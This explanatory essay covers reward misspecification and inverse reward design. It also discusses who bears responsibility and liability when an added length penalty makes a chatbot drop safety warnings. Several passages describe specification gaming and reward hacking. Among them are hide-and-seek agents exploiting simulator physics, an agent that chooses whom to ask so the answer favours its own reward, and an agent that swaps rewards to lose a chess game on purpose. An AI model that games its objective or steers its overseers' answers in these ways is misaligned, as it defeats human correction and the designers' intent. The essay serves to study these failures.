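Suppose the training map has two routes to a target, one across six squares of dirt and the other across four squares of grass. The designer subtracts 1 point per square of dirt and 2 per square of grass, and assigns lava 0 points because they didn't think of it. The robot takes the dirt route. Suppose also that β = 1, that the only other reward the designer might have written would have sent the robot over the grass, and that three objectives were equally likely at the start.

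| Objective | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Score of dirt route | Score of grass route | Chance of writing this reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | 0 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 47% |
| B | −1 | −2 | −20 | −6 | −8 | 88% | 47% |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |

The 88% is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸). Objective C becomes unlikely because a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have sent the robot over it. A is exactly what the designer wrote, but B remains equally likely because both assign the same rewards to everything on the training map.

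On a new map, the short route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. A robot that takes the written reward literally scores the short route at −2 and the detour at −8, so it drives through the lava. Under objective B, the short route scores −42. A robot that compares the routes by their worst scores across all three objectives takes the detour.

Averaging over the objectives would also favour the detour here, but only because B started out as likely as A. If C were left out and B had started at 10% and A at 90%, training on maps without lava couldn't have changed those figures. The short route would then have averaged −6, and a robot that averaged would have taken it. The inference therefore shows only that training left open whether lava is dangerous. The robot avoids the lava because it plans for the worst case. If no objective on the starting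 list had penalised lava, even this cautious robot would have driven through it.

### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grids with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. They counted how often a robot entered the lava when it followed the written reward literally and when it combined inverse reward design with cautious planning.

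In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version, which imitated specification gaming, gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. The training maps didn't show which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

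Two harder versions removed the terrain features and gave the robot 50 numbers for each square instead. In one, the researchers used linear regression to fit the reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. This version is the closest of the four to a learned objective, since the fitted reward gave arbitrary values to lava, which was missing from its data. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

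The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one. Both kinds of robot did worse with the classifier than with the regression, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. These results show that the method can work in tiny worlds where the researchers chose the rewards themselves, but not how well the formula describes the mistakes of real designers.

### How much caution?

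Worst-case planning avoids anything new, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a cautious robot would avoid as carefully as lava.

The robot's choice also depends on the reference point. Suppose route 1 beats route 2 by 5 points under one objective and loses by 1 point under another. If the robot measures both against route 2, route 1's worst score is −1 and route 2's is 0, so it takes route 2. If it measures both against route 1, route 2's worst score is −5 and route 1's is 0, so it takes route 1. Using the robot's starting position as the reference makes it stay put when it is very uncertain, which is another form of the inaction trap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing with typical behaviour in training. They attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps.

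Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a related approach that replaces the list of candidate objectives with a single number. They assume that the written reward and the intended one have a correlation of ρ on the behaviour of a reference policy, and they plan for the worst reward that fits this description. If R is the written reward, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, then the new policy π improves the intended reward by at least

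$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]^2}$$

Planning for the worst case thus penalises distance from familiar behaviour, much like Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the new policy raises the written reward by 1. At a chi-squared divergence of 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At a divergence of 5, it is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the same gain in written reward could come with a real loss.

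The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy sometimes reaches. Elsewhere the worst possible reward has no lower limit, as when the robot meets lava for the first time. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that reached such situations from their worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected given that they were trained for that measure, and stayed competitive on the true reward. To avoid excessive caution, they also tried limiting the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features. This helped less when the true reward depended on features missing from the list. A designer still has to choose ρ, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do it.

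### A penalty outside the setting it was written for

Inverse reward design also suggests how to read a penalty that a designer adds to a learned objective, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test this extension of their argument. The designer didn't write the learned objective but did choose the penalty coefficient, usually after seeing how a policy trained on the sum behaved on some set of prompts. The coefficient is therefore evidence that the designer liked the behaviour on those prompts.

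Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens after watching a chatbot answer casual questions, where nearly all the extra words were padding. The designer may want short answers everywhere, or may only want to remove padding. Both intentions would lead to the same penalty on casual questions.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. A full answer with the necessary warnings has 400 tokens and a learned reward of 6, while a short answer without them has 100 tokens and a learned reward of 5. After the length penalty, the short answer scores 4 and the full answer scores 2. That ranking is right if the designer wanted brevity everywhere, but if the designer only wanted to remove padding, the full answer is better by one point. The system can't determine from the written reward which the designer meant, because the designer never saw the penalty's effect on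 such questions.

Worst-case planning doesn't settle the question either, because the choice again depends on the reference point. A more useful system would detect that this question is unlike the ones behind the penalty and then ask the designer.

The full calculation would also take a huge amount of computation. Z(w) depends on the behaviour under every reward the designer might have written, and for a chatbot each of those could require a separate training run. Even on their small grids, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate the calculation. One method used a random sample of alternative rewards. The other treated the behaviour that the written reward produced in training as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

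### When the designer was wrong in training too

The method assumes that the written reward works fairly well in training. Suppose the designer in the first example holds objective C and doesn't mind grass, but mistakenly writes a reward that sends the robot over the dirt. The robot gives C a probability of 6% with β = 1 and about 0.1% with β = 3, so more trust in the designer makes it more confident of the wrong answer. Such mistakes are realistic, since many of the rewards people wrote in Booth and colleagues' study had the wrong optimum.

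Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, reject the assumption because the written rewards in their benchmarks produce very poor behaviour. They keep the written reward and add a correction g, which a neural network learns from human comparisons:

$$\hat r = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

Here the designer writes the main reward and the correction, g, is learned from data, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement in language-model training. Each round consists of training a policy on the current sum of the two, asking for comparisons between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and refitting g.

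Comparisons alone don't determine where the correction should go. If the written reward gives 5 points for driving in circles and 3 for finishing a race, and the rater prefers finishing, g could lower the 5 or raise the 3. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the 5, since written rewards more often fail by giving too much reward to some unforeseen behaviour. They also discourage changes wherever the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Both of these are penalties that could distort the result, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken them as comparisons accumulate.

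The method matched or beat every alternative on the benchmarks tested and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the experiments simulated the comparisons from the true reward, adding random errors. Real raters also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and a correction fitted to their choices would learn those mistakes too.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

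One written reward reveals little more than which behaviour the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight in training, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and later it buys one. Inverse reward design alone couldn't have inferred that she dislikes them, because the nonstop flight was the best choice in training whether or not she did.

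Mindermann and colleagues instead have Alice choose between two rewards that would each lead to a worse flight, one an overnight flight for $6 and the other a daytime flight for $8. Her choice of the daytime flight shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. The program selects the questions with the largest expected reduction in its uncertainty. In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions than the original method after about five answers. Comparing only a few rewards at a time also makes Z(w) much faster to compute. However, they simulated the designer's answers with the same formula they used to interpret them, which favours their method.

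Designers can also write a separate reward for each training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) combines such rewards by multiplying their probabilities under each candidate objective. In its user studies, people tuned rewards for grid worlds and a robot arm. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one for all the environments, and reduced the loss relative to the best possible behaviour in new environments by 69.8%. The gains shrank to 25.7% and 43.6% in follow-up studies that varied the difficulty and number of environments, and were largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. By analogy, a developer might tune separate length penalties for casual chat, medical questions and programming, and treat each as evidence about what users need.

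*Assisted Robust Reward Design*, which proposes new driving situations to the designer, uses the same model of how people write rewards. It tested the method on simulated designers and on 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution. Rewards written with the method's help led to fewer violations of seven driving criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Some proposed situations exposed near misses that broke none of the seven criteria, so a search for violations alone wouldn't have found them. Each update requires planning a route for every candidate objective in every candidate situation, which means 100,000 planning problems for 1,000 objectives and 100 situations.

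Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that none of these questions helps with a feature that appears in no training situation. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, suggests collecting situations the system encounters in use, questioning the designer about each batch, and planning cautiously in the meantime. He reports quick adaptation to new features, but only in 12-by-12 grids.

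### Steering the answer

An agent that can ask questions while pursuing reward may gain by influencing the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money earns 10 points if the answer is "banker", collecting a stethoscope earns 1 point if it is "doctor", and each step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent asks decides its objective. If it asks neither, it weights the two objectives equally.

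They compared this agent with one whose objective is whatever the mother would say if asked, and took her answer as the correct objective for both.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
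| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the agent already knows from training what each parent says, so it learns nothing by asking. It walks to the mother only because her answer makes the money count, though going straight to the money would score higher under either objective. In the middle row, it avoids both parents because an answer would reduce the value of the money, and it earns 4.9 points by its own scoring.

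Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the objective it expects to end up with. They call a process uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts the agent can't change. The process in the bottom row is unriggable, since either parent is equally likely to give either answer, but the agent can still influence it by choosing whose answer counts.

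Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose an agent will be rewarded for winning a chess game, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, but the agent now gets the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier.

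The original form of inverse reward design avoids this problem because the designer writes the reward before the robot acts. Follow-up questions are also safe if the robot's model of the designer is correct, because under Bayes' rule its updated probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, equal its original ones whichever question it asks. The methods above also choose questions to gain information, not reward. The problem returns if the robot's behaviour can change the designer's answers in ways that its model omits, for example by persuading the designer that a penalty is unnecessary.

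As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest having the agent pursue the reward that people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can't influence what they would have written, but somebody has to define it precisely in advance. They warn that a process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for a designer who expects to correct a penalty after seeing it fail. They leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

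## Who is responsible when an added rule goes wrong?

People who disagree about who is responsible for an added rule are often answering different questions. Suppose a company adds a length penalty to a chatbot's reward, and the chatbot begins to leave out safety warnings. "Who is responsible?" may mean who caused the fault, who could have found it before release, or who should pay for the harm. These may be different people. For example, a company may have to pay for a fault that began with a supplier, and the supplier may have had no way of finding it.

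### Blaming the specification

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the designer's task specification, not to the learning algorithm. A researcher testing algorithms can take gaming as a good sign, because the algorithm found a new way to score, but someone who wants the intended task done has to fix the reward. They use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any extra rewards. On this view, a team that adds a penalty has changed the specification and is responsible for the result, even if another company built the reward model.

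If gaming is acceptable behaviour for an algorithm and the remedy belongs to reward design, algorithm researchers could conclude that they have nothing to contribute and can ignore the problem. One answer is that they should at least know about it. If they later deploy a system, they should consult safety researchers and look for general solutions instead of patching each failure. But this advice mostly applies once they have become designers, so it concedes much of the objection.

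Krakovna and colleagues give a better answer in their post, where they ask whether an agent could correct its designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them. Building such an agent would be algorithm research, and inverse reward design is one attempt at it. They also observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly misspecified task, while a weaker one finds something close to what the designer wanted. An engineer who replaces the weak algorithm with the strong one has therefore helped to cause the bad outcome, even though the reward is the same.

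Some penalised systems fail by doing badly even on the literal objective, which is different from gaming it. One example is the inaction trap. Another comes from Li and colleagues' tests, where a length penalty left a mathematics model scoring worse on its own objective. Better training on the same reward would have helped in both cases, so whoever chose the training method shares the blame. The designer is most clearly to blame when training did reach the optimum of what they wrote.

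### Rules that nobody can finish writing

A designer might reply that nobody can write down everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

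Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. The table follows this system from an illustrative starting point.

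| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while the overall value rises to 20 and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be far worse. Choose any level of value, however low. If the system pushes an incomplete reward as high as it will go, the overall value ends at or below that level, provided that:

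1. People want more of every attribute, and the reward rises with every attribute it mentions.
2. Lowering any attribute always makes room to raise another.
3. Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set.
4. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

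The third condition usually comes from diminishing returns. Suppose the reward includes x but not y, x + y can't exceed 0, and the overall value is 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. At x = y = 0, the value is 0. Raising x to 3 lowers y to −3 and the value to about −6. Raising x to 10 lowers the value to about −1,022, because each further unit of x adds half as much value as the last, while each further unit of y lost does twice as much harm. If the value were simply x + y, each gain in x would cancel the loss in y, and the value would stay at 0 however far the system raised x.

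The recommender example shows the rise and fall, but its loss stops at 14.1 because, under its sum-of-squares rule, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

A penalty for low diversity would add one attribute to the reward. The theorem would still apply until the designer had added rules for every missing attribute. But the theorem describes what happens when optimisation has no end. Its conclusion is the same whether the reward omits one attribute or a hundred, and it doesn't predict how soon the harm begins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the paper among works that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimises a flawed objective.

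### What the designer can do instead

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Penalties on side effects have the same problem.

The other remedy is for a person to check the system regularly and change the reward. Without further assumptions, switching the system off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee, because the system might otherwise ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. The person can then reward whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use.

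In the recommender, a unit of resource put into an attribute at level s adds 1/(2s) units of value. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so rewarding only revenue and quality is the right choice. When all four reach 5, each adds 0.1, and the designers should stop the system or change the reward, because the incomplete reward is bad from then on. If they don't, their mistake is keeping that reward, more than omitting diversity and well-being from it in the first place.

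This remedy works only if someone can see diversity and well-being and judge how much they matter, even though nobody managed to put them in the reward. It suits attributes that are hard to write down, but doesn't help with those nobody has thought of.

### The edge of the arena

Designers can easily miss something even in a game with very simple rules. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite.

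Those rewards don't depend on whether an agent stays in the play area. Packt Hub, a technology publisher, reports in its summary of the work that without a penalty for leaving, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. Running away behind a box helps hiders stay out of sight, which is what they were rewarded for. The researchers subtracted 10 points from any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. If the rewards and the penalty both apply at every step, a hidden agent that far outside the square gets a total of −9, which is worse than the −1 for being seen inside it.

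Baker and colleagues describe the penalty as applying to agents, not equipment. Packt Hub also lists hiders that exploited the simulator's contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, so that seekers couldn't use them to climb over walls. Other agents learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor. OpenAI, which ran the project, had not known its simulator allowed some of these strategies.

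This game had no learned objective, so it is evidence only about how well people foresee the rules a task needs. The researchers' arena was small, with at most nine boxes and two ramps, and they still missed some of the rules it needed. It would be harsh to blame them for not predicting the running boxes. Once they had seen the behaviour, though, ignoring it would have been a choice, because they could fix it with one line of code.

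### How contracts cope with missing terms

Lawyers and economists have long experience with agreements that leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete.

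People leave terms out of contracts because they can't think of every event, don't want to pay for more drafting, or know that a court couldn't verify some conditions. Sometimes they deliberately postpone a question until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for each of these reasons and conclude that "reward misspecification is not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

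"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a human worker, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in the way. The robot ignores it, but the worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't cover vases. Courts and social norms supply the penalty that her contract leaves out. She knows that a court might make her pay for the damage, that her employer might fire her, and that she would feel ashamed.

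Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build systems that can consult norms in a similar way. They don't propose writing a community's norms into the system, because that list would be endless too. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, and unacceptable if the patients consider the vase sacred.

Language models have since learned a great deal about norms from text, and a current chatbot can usually explain why a mover shouldn't break a vase. But reward training changes what a system does, so a length penalty can favour dropping a medical warning even if the model could explain why the warning matters.

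The comparison also suggests a way to judge designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research on jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs they need. By the same logic, if designers can't reward other things that matter, they should sometimes weaken or omit a reward for something easy to measure.

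Length is much easier to measure than the usefulness of a caveat. A team that adds a strong length penalty mainly because a program can count words is making a mistake that economists described decades ago. Even a designer who can't predict which term will be missing from the objective can predict that some term will be. Designers can therefore be excused for many particular omissions, but not for failing to watch for them.

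### Can more rules still help?

In debates about dangerous AI, someone often proposes a goal, and a critic describes a disastrous way to achieve it. The first person adds a limit, and the critic finds a way around it. If each limit makes the disaster harder to bring about, this exchange is more like debugging, and enough rounds could make the danger small. A few workarounds therefore don't show that adding limits is pointless, though both people often conclude that it is.

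Supporters of this argument suggest that the designer of a paperclip-making system can cap the number of paperclips, set a deadline, and withhold all reward if the system causes a death, even if it also saves lives. A system that has to make a million paperclips in a year for under $10,000 can do so more easily with an ordinary factory than by taking over the world. The limits only have to make the harmful route less attractive than the ordinary one, even if both remain possible.

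The cap also puts the system outside Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which assumes that the reward keeps rising. The proof of disaster therefore no longer applies, but the system may still be unsafe, because a capped reward gives the same score to every way of reaching the cap, including harmful ones.

The debugging argument depends on how well the system searches. Suppose a reward has 20 loopholes, and training finds each one independently, with a 10% chance for a weak system and a 50% chance for a strong one. The table gives the chance that training finds at least one.

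| Loopholes left | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

Closing 15 loopholes halves the risk from the weak system but barely reduces the risk from the strong one. Designers would have to close nearly all the loopholes before the strong system became much safer. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' warning that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve.

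Critics also object that tight limits make a system less useful, since one that considers only the next minute can't plan a long project. Supporters reply that even a generous limit, such as a trillion paperclips, removes most of the incentive for a takeover while barely reducing usefulness. That seems right for a factory, but it is less clear what the equivalent limit would be for a system that has to plan on a large scale.

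The argument is about preventing a takeover, and its supporters accept that such limits may not prevent ordinary harm. Taking over the world requires many difficult steps, any of which a limit can obstruct, whereas leaving a warning out of an answer takes no special ability. The argument is therefore a good reason for designers to write the obvious limits, but little defence for a team whose length penalty made a chatbot less accurate.

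### One length penalty, several contributors

That team would not have worked alone. Suppose a company had released the most heavily penalised chat model from Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, which answered free-form general-knowledge questions less accurately than the unpenalised model. At least three groups would have contributed to the result.

| Contributor | What they could have known | What they couldn't have known |
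|---|---|---|
| The reward model's maker | Whether the reward model prefers a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a note of doubt | That a customer would combine it with this penalty and this starting model |
| The team that added the penalty | How accuracy and confidence differ with and without the penalty | Why the reward model has its biases, if the maker keeps its data private |
| The benchmark's author | Which abilities the benchmark leaves out | That a company would use the benchmark to approve a length penalty |

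The reward model's maker could have found part of the cause but not the fault itself, because testing a reward model on fixed examples isn't a reliable way to predict what a policy trained on it will do. The team that added the penalty could have found the fault by training one policy with the penalty and one without, then comparing their answers to factual questions.

Scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU held steady in that experiment, so a team that checked only MMLU would have seen no harm. The benchmark's author could have warned users that multiple-choice scores may not reflect the quality of free-form answers, but couldn't have ensured that users read the warning.

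It is harder to say who caused the fault. In this experiment the fault depended on the penalty, but Miao's team reported excessive caution instead when it used a different reward model. The harm came from the combination of the penalty and the reward model, and changing either might have prevented it. The fault therefore had more than one cause, but it is fairly clear that the team that added the penalty could have found it most easily.

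Economic theory offers some support for giving the penalty team the main duty to check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that when a contract leaves gaps, it can be best to give control to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. The penalty team picks the coefficient, the starting model and the release date after the other contributors have finished. The theory is about who should own a business's assets, so it applies here only by analogy.

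In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase "the problem of many hands" to computing. When many people contribute to a system, each can blame the others, and nobody takes responsibility for the whole. One reply is that sharing responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce each person's blame. If three people all knew of a danger and each could have prevented the harm, each may deserve full blame.

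A more practical reply is to assign the duties in advance. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should do this for their most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Named roles could help when somebody notices a problem but lacks the authority to act, as when expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. But these roles apply within one company, and the reward model and benchmark may come from elsewhere.

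### Writing the choices down

It is hard to assign responsibility for a choice that nobody recorded. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose that designers of reinforcement learning systems keep a public record, called a Reward Report, of what they chose to reward and why. It covers the kinds of feedback the system uses, the measures the designers considered, and why they thought each part of the specification was appropriate. It also includes when they will revise the report after seeing how the system behaves.

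They argue that the risks in reinforcement learning come from the initial specification, whereas the main risks in ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, such as an unfair decision. Teaching self-driving cars to behave well, for example, may first require somebody to define good traffic flow, and checking outputs afterwards would miss that choice.

They also ask whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos on Facebook or from the company's decision to optimise a socially undesirable measure. A Reward Report would show what the company had decided to optimise, but it wouldn't settle the question.

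For a length penalty, an entry might contain the following:

- **Purpose:** to cancel the reward model's preference for padding, not to make every answer short.
- **Setting:** 4 points per 100 tokens, chosen for one version of the reward model and one starting model.
- **Checks:** accuracy on free-form questions, stated confidence and flattery, each with and without the penalty.
- **Review:** whenever the reward model or starting model changes, or accuracy falls by more than two percentage points.

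The first line may be the most useful, because outsiders can't tell whether a penalty failed without knowing its purpose, and they can't learn the purpose from its formula. The second and fourth lines would make it harder to quietly relax a requirement by changing a coefficient.

Gilbert and colleagues want these records to help regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups, and to let people challenge design choices in court. That last aim could work against the others, because a company that expects its opponents to read its records has a reason to write them vaguely, or to avoid tests whose results it would have to include. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring particular tests.

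A complete and honest report can still describe a bad decision. If the penalty team had written that it would check only MMLU, and then done so, its report would have been accurate, but the chatbot would still have got worse. However, a reviewer could have noticed the missing test before release. Gilbert and colleagues hope that designers in safety-critical fields will eventually be like civil engineers, with credentials that public authorities can certify.

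### When nobody could have known

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People usually deserve blame only for things they could foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning system can fully predict what it will learn, so there may be harms for which nobody deserves blame. The European Parliament raised a similar worry in a 2017 resolution, which described the shortcomings of ordinary liability rules for robots that learn from experience and behave in unforeseeable ways (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

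A team may be responsible for an added penalty's side effects even if it couldn't predict them. It may not foresee that a length penalty will make a chatbot overconfident, but it can still know that penalties often have side effects and that a comparison run would reveal many of them. The team fully controls whether it releases the chatbot without that comparison. Similarly, people blame a driver who speeds through fog even though the driver couldn't have known which car would be in the way.

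Research also changes what a team can be expected to foresee. Before anyone had reported that length penalties could cause overconfidence, a team that missed the problem had a fair excuse. That excuse has been much weaker since Lamparth and colleagues published their results and a testing procedure in 2026. Even so, a careful team can run every known test and still release a system with a fault nobody has described. Blaming that team would be unfair, but somebody still has to bear the cost of the harm.

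### Who should pay?

A legal system can require payment without blaming anyone. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software and AI systems count as products. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), explains that an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires, and courts can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect.

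That defence depends on what science made it possible to discover, not on what the company knew. If a company's length penalty removed warnings about dangerous combinations of medicines, the company would probably struggle to use the defence, because comparing answers with and without the penalty is a known and simple test. The injured person would still have to show that the missing warning made the chatbot defective and led to the injury. A lower score on trivia questions would be unlikely to meet these requirements.

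The rules also help to identify who is liable. According to Eversheds Sutherland, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. A company that retrains an open model with a length penalty and sells the result might therefore be liable in place of the model's developer. It is less clear whether the reward model's maker would be liable, because a reward model helps to train the chatbot but isn't usually part of what the customer receives. The creator of a benchmark hasn't supplied the chatbot.

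This roughly matches the earlier answer about who could most easily have found the fault, and it gives that company a reason to look for it. But it can be hard on a small company that had no access to the reward model's training data. Such a company could try to recover some of the cost from the supplier, if it had the bargaining power to get that written into their contract.

This protection has important limits. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses. If a badly chosen penalty leads an agent to skip a payment check, the customer could lose a lot of money and have no claim under the directive. The directive also covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, which may exclude a system that does damage during testing. Jahangir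 (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over such cases.

The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill some of the gaps, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud. National laws still govern claims outside the harmonised rules, and they may require the injured person to work out what went wrong and who was at fault. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back.
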